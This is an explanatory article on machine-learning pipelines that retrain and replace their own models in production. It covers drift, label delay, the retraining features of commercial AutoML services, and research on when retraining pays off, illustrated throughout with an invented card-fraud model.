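# Machine-learning pipelines that update themselves in production: how they work and what would make them safe

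## What a self-updating pipeline is

A self-updating machine-learning pipeline is software that retrains, tests and replaces its own deployed model as new data arrive, without a person starting or approving each update. In the more familiar approach, a team trains, tests and deploys a model, then returns to it when its predictions have visibly got worse. A self-updating pipeline automates that later work, including the judgement of whether a new model is good enough to use. That judgement is the hard part, because it may have to rely on evidence that is weeks old.

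### Models, training and AutoML

A machine-learning model turns inputs into a prediction. A card-fraud model, for instance, takes the features of a payment (the amount, the country, the type of shop, the time since the card's last use) and estimates the probability of fraud as a number between 0 and 1. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model as the structure and parameters a system needs to make predictions. Most of those parameters are weights, numbers that determine how much each input affects the output.

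Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the model on past payments with known outcomes, compares each prediction with the correct answer (the label), and adjusts the weights to reduce the overall error. A model can match its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so the team keeps some labelled data, called a holdout, out of training and uses it only for testing.

Training is one step in a pipeline, which is the whole process of turning raw records into a model that can make predictions. Somebody also has to collect the raw payment records, clean them, compute the features, pick a learning algorithm and choose its hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the size of each weight adjustment.

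Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses and tunes these steps. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) gives the usual formal statement, a search for the algorithm $A$ and settings $\lambda$ with the lowest average error:

$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)},\,\lambda}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{test}}\right)$$

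The software splits the data $K$ times into a training part and a test part. For each combination it tries, it trains on the training part, measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the test part, and averages the loss over the $K$ splits. It cannot try every combination, and the systems differ mainly in how they choose which ones to try. Auto-sklearn uses earlier results to pick the next trial, TPOT and GAMA derive new pipelines from the better earlier ones, and H2O samples at random.

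That formula does not include time. The data set $D$ is fixed, and the search ends when it finds a good pipeline for $D$. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) similarly criticizes the classical systems for automating model development without reasoning about failures after deployment. The review *AutonoML* (2020) proposed a separate name, autonomous machine learning, for systems that would also deploy and maintain their models, with people only setting up the task and supplying expert knowledge.

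### An invented example

A hypothetical card-fraud model illustrates the difficulties. It scores 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent, and the correct label for each payment arrives 30 days later. At any moment, the model has scored 30 million payments whose outcomes are still unknown, about 60,000 of them fraudulent. Accuracy is almost useless for judging such a model, because one that labeled every payment genuine would be right 99.8% of the time and catch no fraud.

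Real fraud is rarer than in the invented example. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts card fraud in 2024 at 0.014% to 0.016% of payments by number and 0.033% by value. At the rate by number, the invented model would process roughly 150 fraudulent payments a day, which would make every statistical test harder.

The 30-day delay is also a simplification. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022) found that one real system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders sometimes reported a fraud weeks later. Thirty days is a cautious cut-off that leaves time for most late reports.

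It is less realistic to assume that every label arrives. Fraud labels come from investigations, disputes and chargebacks (payments the bank reverses after a complaint). As Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, the bank's own decisions affect which outcomes it can observe. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the customer was genuine. This creates a feedback loop in which the model's output shapes the data for its successor.

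### Retraining, online learning and continual learning

Retraining means fitting a new model on data that includes recent examples, then replacing the old model with it. The fraud team might do this every Sunday on the latest 90 days of labelled payments, or whenever some measure of change crosses a threshold. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes fixed schedules and static thresholds as common practice. The model in service, the incumbent, stays unchanged while the software trains the proposed replacement, the candidate, so a test can compare the two.

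Online learning has no such pause, because the algorithm adjusts the weights after every example or small batch. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) lists the strict rules used in streaming machine learning research: the learner sees each item once, spends very little time on it, keeps its memory small relative to the length of the stream, and must be ready to predict at any point. As a result, the model in service is always slightly different from the one that somebody last examined. An operator can still save and test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, but has to decide how often.

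Researchers use "continual learning" to mean learning from one body of data after another without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as training on new data overwrites them. Suppose the bank buys a competitor in another country and trains its model on the new customers' payments. A continual-learning method should leave the model as good as before on the old customers' payments. Streaming methods, according to Cossu and colleagues, instead fit the model to current data, let old knowledge go, and relearn it from scratch if it becomes useful again.

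Usage outside these research fields is loose. Google's glossary treats "online" as a synonym for "dynamic" and applies both to any model that engineers retrain frequently. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter from a textbook on designing machine-learning systems, uses "continual learning" for the continual updating of deployed models in general. This loose usage causes mistakes because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. For example, a fraud model retrained from scratch each week on a 90-day window can lose the ability to detect a trick that thieves last used 100 days ago. A training method designed to protect old weights would not help, because the examples have left the window and each retraining starts without the old weights.

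### How the data change

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between the inputs $x$ and the correct answers $y$. A fraud model, for example, estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of fraud given a payment's features.

Sometimes only the inputs change, meaning that $P(x)$ shifts while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but brightness and contrast are unlike anything in training. Cossu and colleagues explain why the model may still need an update. If many of the new inputs fall in a region where training data were sparse, the model has only a rough approximation of the true rule there, so it makes more errors even though the rule hasn't changed.

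Class frequencies can also change while each class looks the same as before, so $P(y)$ moves but $P(x \mid y)$ is constant. Suppose a batch of stolen card numbers goes on sale and the fraud rate in the invented example doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, with each fraud resembling the earlier ones. The model's ranking of payments remains sound, but its probabilities are now too low. By Bayes' rule, a payment that should have scored 10% before the sale should score about 18% after it. The textbook categories overlap here, since a change in $P(y)$ alone has also changed $P(y \mid x)$.

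In real concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. For example, small online gift card purchases might almost always be genuine until a gang starts using them to test stolen card numbers. After that, training on the old examples teaches the model to give the wrong answer for these payments.

An upstream fault, by contrast, changes the recorded inputs while customers and thieves behave as before. For example, the company relaying payments might update its software and begin to send amounts in cents instead of euros, so that a €40 dinner arrives as 4,000. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) calls adapting to such corruption "an error rather than a repair". A pipeline that retrains on the faulty records will learn that amounts in the thousands are ordinary. Once an engineer corrects the feed, it will give a thief's €4,000 purchase the same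 score as a €40 dinner. The right response is to fix the feed and keep the damaged records out of training.

Sadeghian and colleagues note that corruption and real drift can look alike to a detector that watches the error rate. Monitoring the inputs has a similar problem, because a real shift in customers' habits would also change $P(x)$. An automatic rule to retrain whenever drift is detected therefore does the right thing in the gift-card example but makes matters worse in the cents example.

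### Late labels, and testing before training

Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. Sadeghian and colleagues handle it by letting the system compute anything that depends only on inputs up to the present time, $t$, and anything that needs correct answers, such as accuracy, only up to $t - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the delay.

In the fraud example $\tau$ is 30 days, so a candidate trained on day 100 has no labelled payments from after day 70. If the gift-card gang began work on day 71, the training data contains no labelled examples of its fraud. The first evidence of how the candidate performs on live payments arrives on day 130. Because of the same delay, amounts corrupted on day 50 become labelled training examples on day 80, perhaps long after the engineers fixed the feed and forgot about the fault.

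Deng proves that better statistics alone cannot close the gap. The argument imagines two worlds that match in everything the bank can observe today, including all the labels that have arrived. In one, every payment the system is currently approving automatically is genuine; in the other, every one is fraudulent. Any decision procedure must act identically in both, so none can guarantee a limit on today's error rate without some assumption about how far the unseen labels may differ from the old ones. Deng proposes that the organisation state a maximum rate of change in advance and widen the margin of safety as the evidence ages. If the stated rate is too low, the guarantee weakens accordingly. Monitoring the scores for movement does not remove the need for this assumption, since fraud can change while the scores stay the same.

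The standard way to measure a model on a stream is test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation. The model makes a prediction, the label arrives, and the software records whether the prediction was right before the model may learn from the example. Each example is a fair test because the model has not yet trained on it, and the running score follows the data as they change, which a score on a fixed holdout cannot do. In the textbook version described by Cossu and colleagues, each label arrives before the next input. In the fraud example, 30 million payments arrive between a prediction and its label, so the system has to store each prediction and score it a month later.

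The running score from test-then-train also does not measure forgetting, as Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments*. They suggest separate test sets for older material that still matters. If a fraud trick is absent from this month's payments, for example, this month's score does not show whether the model can still catch it.

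### A reference architecture

*Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019) sets out an early and unusually complete plan for putting these pieces together. Its five authors, all researchers at Amazon, presented it at a 2018 workshop. They object to the normal practice of testing a trained model only at deployment, like any other software component. Because the data keep changing, the test results become less valid over time even if the model's weights stay the same. The tests therefore need rerunning for as long as the model is in service. The paper calls this "progression testing", by analogy with the regression tests that check whether new code has broken old functions. *Data Science and Digital Systems* (2019) argues for the same practice under the name "continual regression testing". Test results can go out of date quickly, as in the invented fraud model, whose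 newest labelled test data are already 30 days old on the day of release.

The paper's design processes continuous streams of data. When data arrives faster than the training software can handle, a component called the sketcher reduces it to a sample or summary. The baseline is uniform sampling, which has an error of about 3% for 1,000 records. That would work poorly for fraud detection, where 1,000 payments contain two frauds on average.

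The joiner matches late labels to their inputs. In the fraud example, it has to hold 30 million open cases and attach each label to the features as they stood when the model made its prediction. A mismatch would pass incorrect training examples to every later stage.

Data monitoring watches the inputs for anomalies and drift. It should report at least the type of shift, its size and a measure of uncertainty, and preferably also which feature changed. Diethe and colleagues acknowledge that the most direct methods, which track the model's errors or keep a fresh holdout, need labels, so in most cases a system will have to compare the distributions of old and new inputs instead. They regard gradual drift as the hardest to detect. Prediction monitoring applies similar checks to the model's outputs, so that a sudden doubling in the share of payments scored as suspicious would trigger an alert the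 same day. It also records context, such as the time since the last retraining and what another round would cost.

These components rely on data reservoirs, a model store, and logs that record everything else. The reservoirs hold past examples for training and validation within a fixed storage limit, and the paper's validation sample favours recent data. The model store keeps earlier versions so that an investigator can find out which model made a given decision and the operator can put an old one back into service (a rollback).

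The trainer wraps whatever training code a team already has and can add an automatic hyperparameter search. It passes finished models to the predictor, which deploys them and answers live requests. This handoff is the least detailed part of the plan, which provides validation data but sets no standard that a candidate must meet before it replaces the current model. A replacement could cause problems even without a drop in accuracy because, according to the paper, other systems may be calibrated to the old model's output. If the fraud team's reviewers open every payment scored above 0.8, a candidate that ranks payments better but gives higher scores throughout could flag more payments than they can review.

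The policy engine decides when to act and what to do, based on the monitors' findings, the costs and the business's targets. It can retrain the model, keep it as it is, go back to an earlier one, or adapt a model by transfer learning, which reuses what the model learned on related data. It also decides how far back the training data should reach. Newer examples are usually more relevant, but a retailer may need data from the same season last year. A few fixed rules can be enough for simple cases. For the rest, Diethe and colleagues would like the engine to learn its policy by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favoring those that produce better results.

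The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. It describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody can develop methods for self-maintaining systems without data from such systems. It also predicts that a policy engine will make some poor decisions while it learns. For the fraud model, an engine that waited for the labels on each decision before making the next would learn from only about twelve decisions a year.

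## What current AutoML services automate

Current AutoML services cover only part of the update loop. All of them automate the search for a good model, but they differ in what they automate after deployment. DataRobot can retrain a model and put the new version into service. Amazon SageMaker Canvas can refresh a data set and run predictions on a schedule. Google's service can send an alert when the data change, but leaves the response to the customer. None of the three vendors' guides to these features describes a statistical test that a new model must pass before it replaces the current one.

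### DataRobot's retraining policies

DataRobot sells a platform for building and running predictive models, and its retraining feature comes closest to a self-updating pipeline. According to DataRobot's *Retraining*, a customer registers a data set for retraining and can then attach up to five policies to each deployed model. Each policy sets when to retrain, how to build the new model and what to do with it.

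A DataRobot policy can start on a schedule, from daily to once every three months, or when the model's status falls. DataRobot grades accuracy and drift in traffic-light colours, using definitions the customer configures, and a policy can respond to a change such as a drop from green to yellow. Each policy can have only one such condition, and it can't start again until the current run has finished. A person can also start a run manually.

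Label delay weakens both status triggers. DataRobot says the accuracy trigger works best for customers who learn the correct answers quickly. For the fraud model, this trigger would respond to the gift-card gang at least a month late. The drift trigger needs no labels and can fire immediately, but the retraining data would not yet contain labelled examples of the gang's fraud.

DataRobot can build the new model by rerunning the current model's pipeline on new data, with the same hyperparameters or newly tuned ones. It can also run the customer's own retraining code. DataRobot recommends a new search with Autopilot, its AutoML software, which may choose a different algorithm. For regular use, it suggests rerunning the same pipeline often, perhaps daily, to keep the choice of model stable, and searching for alternatives weekly or monthly.

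All the policies on a deployment use the same data set, and each run takes either the latest version of that data set or a new snapshot of its source. The amount of history the model learns from therefore depends on which data the customer included.

By default, DataRobot adds the new model as a candidate and notifies the deployment's owners, who decide whether to promote it. According to DataRobot's *Configure retraining*, the platform compares the models by running the candidates on requests that the incumbent has already answered. All the models therefore score the same payments, but only the incumbent's answers affect customers.

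Each deployment has five slots for candidate models, and a retraining policy's newest model replaces the last one that policy added. This makes frequently retrained models hard to evaluate when labels arrive late. Under a daily policy, each fraud candidate would lose its slot after one day, about four weeks before the first label for any of its predictions arrived. Under a policy that runs every three months, a candidate would keep its slot for about 90 days, and by then the team would know the outcomes of everything it scored in the first 60. DataRobot does not score these candidates on past data instead, because some of that data may have been in their training sets.

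A customer can choose automatic replacement instead, which DataRobot considers suitable for frequent updates, such as daily ones. The platform then requests the swap as soon as the new model exists. The request still goes through the customer's approval policies, which may require a reviewer to sign off, depending on the deployment's owners and importance level. If no review is required, retraining and replacement run without human involvement. Autopilot picks a winner from the models it has just trained, but the guide includes no requirement that the winner outperform the model already in service.

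Holdout scores are a poor substitute for that comparison when the records are time-stamped. If the customer reuses the incumbent's settings, DataRobot keeps the holdout period the same length but moves it to the end of the new data set. The incumbent's score might then come from two weeks in March and the candidate's from two weeks in June. If fraud was easier to spot in June, the candidate could score higher even if it were the worse model. A fair test would score both models on the same two weeks.

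According to DataRobot's *Manage Automated Retraining policies*, an operator can cancel a run until it reaches the replacement step, and the platform keeps a history of successful and failed runs. Neither guide mentions automatically restoring the old model if the new one does badly. The feature doesn't support some models, including anomaly detection models, which look for unusual cases without labels, and imported model packages.

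### Services that leave retraining to the customer

SageMaker Canvas is Amazon's tool for building models without writing code. AWS's *How to manage automations* lists two jobs that Canvas can do on a schedule: updating a data set and generating a batch of predictions from an existing model. Neither rebuilds the model. A customer can set up at most 20 of these automations. They pause when the customer logs out and resume at the next login, so a company that wants new forecasts every night has to keep a session open.

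To update a dataset, Canvas checks a storage folder hourly, daily or weekly and imports all the files in it. AWS's *Configure automatic updates for a dataset* warns that automatic updates do not check the schema, meaning the expected columns and their types. A mismatch appears only as an error when the job runs. A payment feed that switched from euros to cents would cause no error, because the column would still contain numbers.

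Uploading a file overwrites any earlier file with the same name, and customers can build models only from the latest version of a data set. If a team used the same file name for its sales every week, each upload would remove the previous week's sales from the data available for training.

A person has to update the model itself. In AWS's *Adding model versions in Amazon SageMaker Canvas*, the user clones an existing version or creates a new one, then compares its accuracy with that of earlier versions. Models that make predictions from text or images can have only one version. In a walkthrough on AWS's machine-learning blog, Canvas refreshes the data, a person evaluates the model and retrains it if necessary, and Canvas then runs the predictions. Engineers who want to automate evaluation and retraining have to build a pipeline with Amazon's developer tools.

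In April 2026, Google made Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and its AutoML service is now called Agent Platform AutoML (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Introduction to tabular data* describes a workflow with five steps: gathering data, preparing it, training a model, evaluating it, and deploying it to make predictions. The customer reviews the test results and decides whether the model is good enough. Google also offers AutoML's search as a software library component that engineers can include in their own larger pipelines (Google Cloud, *Tabular Workflows on Agent Platform*).

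Google has a separate monitoring service for deployed models. It compares recent inputs with a baseline and sends an alert when the distance between them exceeds a threshold. The customer can then re-evaluate or retrain the model, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. The version with full production support uses a default threshold of 0.3 for every feature, which can miss large changes. For example, L-infinity, one of Google's distance measures for categorical features, is the largest change in any single category's share. If gift cards rose from 1% of payments to 20%, the distance would be 0.19, too small to trigger an alert. A newer version, still in preview, can also monitor the model's predictions and how much each feature contributes to them.

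Databricks and Microsoft offer similar searches. Databricks' *What is AutoML?* describes software that cleans the data, trains and tunes several algorithms, and presents the results, with a notebook of source code for each trial. Databricks removed AutoML from its standard machine-learning software with Runtime 18.0 ML, but customers can still install it separately. Microsoft says Azure's automated machine learning trains a set of models and recommends the best one for the customer's data. *Azure Machine Learning* (Berry, 2026) describes deployment and monitoring tools in the surrounding platform, so customers have some of the parts needed for an update loop.

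Vendors sometimes withdraw these products, and customers may lose the ability to update a model months before it stops making predictions. Google Cloud's list of discontinued features includes AutoML Text, which sorted documents and extracted information from them. Customers could no longer train or update most of its models after September 15, 2024, but could use existing ones until June 15, 2025. For those nine months, a pipeline built on one of the affected models could still serve predictions but could not retrain the model in response to drift. Google directed these customers to its Gemini language models. It also shut down the older versions of its Tables, Vision and Natural Language products in the summer of 2024, and closed AutoML Video in July 2025.

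The main function of Microsoft's Personalizer was to learn while in use. An application sent it a description of the situation and a set of possible actions, such as which article to show a visitor, and Personalizer used reinforcement learning to improve its choices. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* reported that Microsoft had stopped customers from creating new Personalizer resources and would retire the service on October 1, 2026.

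### What the customer has to build

MLOps (machine-learning operations) automates the testing and release of models in production, much as software teams automate the testing and release of code. Google Cloud's *MLOps* divides it into three levels of maturity. At level 0, which Google considers the most common, every step is manual. Data scientists hand a trained model to engineers, who deploy it. The team releases a new version only a couple of times a year. It does not log the model's predictions, so it may not notice when the model gets worse.

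Level 1 adds continuous training, meaning automatic retraining on fresh data. The team deploys the whole training pipeline instead of a finished model. The pipeline can run on demand, on a schedule, when new data arrive, when performance falls, or when the inputs change significantly. The customer has to supply these triggers, automatic checks on the data and the new model, and a store for records of each run, including a pointer to the previous model in case the team needs to roll back. Google also suggests an optional feature store, a shared database that gives training and live prediction the same feature values.

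The data check determines whether the pipeline trains a new model. Under Google's rule, the pipeline should stop for an investigation if the data break the expected schema, for example because features are missing or have unexpected values. If the statistical properties of the data have changed significantly, it should retrain. The cents fault in the fraud example could lead to either response. If an engineer has set a plausible range for payment amounts, values in the hundreds of thousands will stop the pipeline. Without such a limit, the faulty amounts look like a change in spending, and under the rule the pipeline should retrain on them.

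A new model then has to do better than the current one on a test set, and it should perform consistently across segments of the data, such as regions. Before full release, it goes through a canary release, which sends it a small share of live traffic, or an A/B test, which compares results from users assigned to different models. Google does not specify how much better the new model must be on the test set. Suppose the fraud team tests on 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, and the current model catches 150 frauds while the new one catches 153. The new model passes, although another sample of the same size could easily reverse the result.

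Level 2 adds automatic building and testing of the pipeline's own code, so that data scientists can try new features or algorithms quickly. People still analyze the data and models, and Google recommends that engineers release new pipeline code to production by hand after several successful runs in a pre-production environment. DataRobot's scheduled Autopilot runs don't fit neatly into this scheme, because a routine retraining can change the algorithm as well as the weights. Neither do research systems that search for a new pipeline as the data change.

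The table compares the level 1 design with the three services. "Not documented" means the guides discussed above do not mention a feature, though it may still exist.

| Service or design | Trigger for retraining | New search | Protection against forgetting | Statistical update gate | Staged release | Automatic rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot retraining policies | Schedule, accuracy status, drift status or manual start | Optional, through Autopilot | Not documented | Not documented; owners can compare models on the same requests | Not documented; candidates can score past live requests | Not documented |
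| Amazon SageMaker Canvas | Manual; schedules cover only data updates and predictions | When a user builds a new version | Not documented | Not documented; users can compare versions | Not documented | Not documented |
| Google Agent Platform AutoML | Manual; separate monitoring can send alerts | When a customer starts training | Not documented | Not documented; customers review test results | Not documented | Not documented |
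| Google's MLOps level 1, built by the customer | Manual start, schedule, new data, worse performance or changed inputs | Not documented; new ideas require a new pipeline version | Not documented | Must beat the current model; no statistical test specified | Canary release or A/B test | Recommended as a possible response to monitoring |

The level 1 check on segments could catch some forgetting, but only if the team had kept labelled examples of the old material and defined them as a segment.

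### How engineers update models in practice

Interviews with engineers suggest that retraining a model is easier to automate than deciding whether to release it. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers working on applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The engineers worked in a continual loop of collecting and labelling data, experimenting, evaluating models over several stages of deployment, and watching for drops in performance. The researchers concluded that success depended on how quickly a team can try ideas (velocity), how early it catches the bad ones (validation), and how well it keeps track of earlier models and data (versioning).

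A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), groups model retraining with automated jobs that run on a schedule, but describes evaluation and deployment as centred on people. The researchers had expected deployment to be easier to automate and to need less supervision. Sadeghian and colleagues cite the study as evidence that practitioners routinely monitor their models, escalate problems to a person and revert bad deployments. Diethe and colleagues wanted to automate much of that decision-making with a policy engine.

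Eighteen interviews can show that engineers work in these ways, but not how common each practice is. They also can't show whether human checks catch more bad models than an automatic test would. The engineers may keep a person at the release step because it works well, or because they don't have an automatic test they trust.

A newer interview study, *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), covers the earlier job of turning a prototype into a production system, so it does not show how often teams retrain automatically. Its 13 participants all worked in Europe and had a median of four years' experience. They ranged from data scientists and engineers to product leads and academic researchers. Two pilot interviews with PhD students showed that people understood "deployment" differently. Vendors also use terms loosely. AWS, for example, uses "automated workflow" for a Canvas setup in which the data and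 predictions change every day but the model stays the same.

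## Deciding when to retrain

A self-updating pipeline needs a rule for when to train a new model. The usual triggers are a scheduled date, a measured drop in accuracy, or an alarm from a drift detector, a statistical test for changes in the data. Any of these can trigger retraining when a new model would not help, so researchers have developed rules that weigh the expected benefit of retraining against its cost.

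A calendar trigger needs no measurements, and its cost is easy to predict. However, it retrains the model even when nothing has changed, and after a real change it leaves the old model in service until the next scheduled date.

An accuracy trigger averages the model's recent errors and starts retraining when the average crosses a threshold. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), for example, used a threshold of 27% for a model that normally got 23.8% of cases wrong. A threshold close to the normal error rate lets random variation trigger retraining, while a much higher one delays retraining that is needed. In the fraud example, an accuracy trigger would also run a month behind.

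A drift alarm compares recent records with earlier ones. It can monitor either the model's errors or its inputs.

### How ADWIN detects a change

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is a widely used drift detector. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it so that users would not have to guess in advance how quickly their data change (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007). It reads a stream of numbers, such as a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and keeps the recent ones in a window whose length varies.

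Whenever a number arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window and tries splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ numbers and a newer part with $n_1$. It compares the averages of the two parts. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the largest difference it will put down to chance is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the false-alarm probability that the user will accept at each step. If the difference exceeds $\varepsilon$ for any split, ADWIN deletes the oldest numbers until no split exceeds its bound. A pipeline can treat this deletion as a signal to retrain.

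Suppose a model made 60 errors in 600 older predictions (10%) and 60 errors in the 200 newest (30%). With $\delta = 0.002$, the bound is 0.218. The error rates differ by only 0.20, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. After 60 more predictions with 18 errors, the newer part still has an error rate of 30%, but the bound has fallen to 0.199, so ADWIN raises an alarm. It first deletes only about 25 of the oldest predictions, enough to bring the difference back within the bound, and deletes more as further errors arrive.

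In this example the error rate tripled overnight, and ADWIN needed roughly 260 labelled predictions to confirm it. A slow rise is harder to detect because the older and newer parts of the window never differ as sharply.

### Why input alarms mislead

An alarm that monitors the inputs doesn't have to wait for labels, but it can go off when the model is working well. Dasari compared the earlier and later halves of a public data set of 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A standard statistical test showed changes in 190 of the 428 input features, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. With so many records, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Other changes are large but affect features that the model barely uses.

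Input alarms can also miss a change that matters. In the invented fraud example, suppose customers make 100 small online gift card purchases a day, almost all of them genuine, and the gang starts making another 100. The probability that such a purchase is fraudulent rises from almost zero to about a half. But these purchases have only grown from 0.01% to 0.02% of the day's payments, a change far below Google's default alert threshold of 0.3.

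Monitoring the errors instead does not always help. On the same card data, ADWIN used up its entire retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of Dasari's 54 trial configurations. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made the error stream very volatile. Even when an alarm is correct, retraining may not be the right response, since the cause may be a fault such as the switch from euros to cents.

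### Weighing the gain against the cost

The idea of treating an update as an investment goes back to Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*. They objected that most algorithms for changing data assumed a model should update as soon and as often as possible. They proposed keeping the previous model running alongside the new one until the next update, and adding up the difference between the two models' errors. Dividing this gain by the cost of the update gives the return on investment. The cost includes computing, labelling, sending data, and any predictions the system delays or misses while it updates.

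They tested the idea on eight months of hourly data from a chemical reactor, where the model had to predict the activity of a catalyst. Updating after every reading gave the best accuracy, but updating every 54 readings, or a little over two days, gave the highest return on investment. The experiment counted only computing costs and set the other three to zero. The researchers note, however, that chemical plants often have to obtain the correct answers by hand in a laboratory. Including that expense would probably have favoured even fewer updates.

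The ratio is useful for comparing policies, but maximizing it can lead to too little retraining. Suppose one update costs €10,000 and saves €100,000, and a second costs the same and saves another €50,000. Making both lowers the return from 10 to 7.5, but the second update still leaves the company €40,000 better off. For a single decision, it is better to compare the expected gain directly with the cost and retrain when

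$$g \times N \times e > c$$

Here $g$ is the expected reduction in the error rate, $N$ is the number of predictions before the next change makes the new model outdated, $e$ is the cost of an error, and $c$ is the full cost of retraining, including tests and staff time.

In the fraud example, suppose that the current model misses all of the gang's 100 purchases a day and a retrained model would catch them, a gain of $g = 0.0001$ on a million payments a day. If a missed fraud costs €100 on average, the new model would save €10,000 a day (ignoring the cost of checking the genuine purchases it also flags). Retraining that costs €50,000 would pay for itself in five days. If the gang keeps using the trick for 60 days, $N$ is 60 million and the total saving would be €600,000.

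The label delay prevents the bank from saving most of that money. The gang starts on day 71, but no labelled examples of its fraud exist until day 101. Suppose the team waits until day 110, when it has labels for the first ten days of the fraud, and puts a new model into service the next morning. By then the bank has lost €400,000. Only 20 of the 60 days remain, so the new model saves €200,000, still well above its cost. If the trick lasts 45 days, retraining only breaks even, and if it lasts 40 days or less, the bank spends €50,000 on a model that enters service after the fraud has ended. $N$ should therefore include only predictions made from the day the new model enters service.

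Getting labels faster can be worth more than improving the trigger. If an alarm prompted investigators to check a sample of the new gift card purchases immediately, and the new model went into service 25 days sooner, the bank would save another €250,000, enough to pay for a lot of investigation.

The number of predictions before the next change is also uncertain. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) analyze how to spend a limited training budget when the data change abruptly at random times. In their mathematical model, each change raises the expected error, and training then reduces it with diminishing returns. They prove that the best policy is always to train either at the maximum rate or not at all. Training at the maximum rate right after a change and then stopping is optimal only if the expected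 remaining time until the next change shrinks as time passes since the last one.

Fraud might not follow that pattern. Suppose half of all tricks last ten days and half last 100. A new trick has an expected life of 55 days, but one that survives the first ten will last another 90, so it can be better to wait and see whether a trick survives before retraining. Beytur and colleagues assume that data from the new situation are available at once. But in the fraud example, the newest labels on day 110 come from day 80, so the team can't tell whether it is dealing with a ten-day trick that ended a month ago or a 100-day trick with 60 days left.

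### Forecasting the benefit

A fall in accuracy is easier to measure than the gain from retraining. The task may simply have become harder, in which case a new model would do no better than the old one. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) therefore forecasts the accuracy of both the current model and the models that future retraining would produce.

Their method records how a few past models performed on later data. A simple regression then predicts future error rates from the model's age, the date and the measured drift. Because there are so few examples, the method predicts a range of possible error rates for each future model. It uses these ranges to total the costs of retraining now and of waiting, takes a pessimistic estimate of each total (the 95th percentile), and chooses the cheaper option. The user supplies the ratio $\alpha = c/(eN)$,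 where $N$ is now the number of predictions in one period. For the fraud example, with a period of one day, $\alpha$ is 0.0005, so retraining costs as much as raising the error rate by 0.05 percentage points for one day.

Regol and colleagues tested the method on five real data sets and two synthetic ones over a range of retraining costs. They compared it with several drift detectors and with CARA, a cost-aware method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). One version of CARA retrains on a fixed schedule, with the frequency tuned on past data. The new method's combined cost of errors and retraining was 2% to 19% lower than this version's across the data sets. The new method had the lowest combined cost overall on six of the seven data sets, and CARA's standard version had a slightly lower one on the seventh, which covered flight delays.

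Part of this advantage came from choosing how often to retrain. On a task of predicting whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall, the tuned schedule retrained once whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The forecasting method almost never retrained when retraining was expensive. When it was cheap, the method retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for the schedule. A policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%, so the forecasts left considerable room for improvement.

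### Comparisons with the same number of updates

An experiment can isolate the value of good timing only if the method being tested and the schedule it is compared with make the same number of updates. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a policy that updates the model when the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold. The estimate rises when the model's current loss is well above its best past loss, or has just gone up. The threshold depends on a running total. If the limit is updates in 10% of time steps, each update adds 0.9 to the total and each step without one subtracts 0.1, so a burst of updates raises the threshold for the next one.

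The researchers tested RCCDA on image recognition, simulating drift by gradually or suddenly replacing the images with ones in another style. Each policy was allowed to update in 10% of the steps. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, RCCDA averaged 72.8% accuracy when the changes came in bursts, compared with 65.1% for evenly spaced updates. When the changes came at random times, the averages were 73.0% and 55.3%. On a collection of handwritten and printed digits, the gap was only 1.5 to 2 points when the changes were slow, much less than the variation between runs. Timing matters less when the data change gradually, because an update at almost any moment is about equally useful.

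*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) made a similar comparison for forecasting models. Its learned trigger, PILOT, beat the same number of evenly spaced updates on seven of eight data sets.

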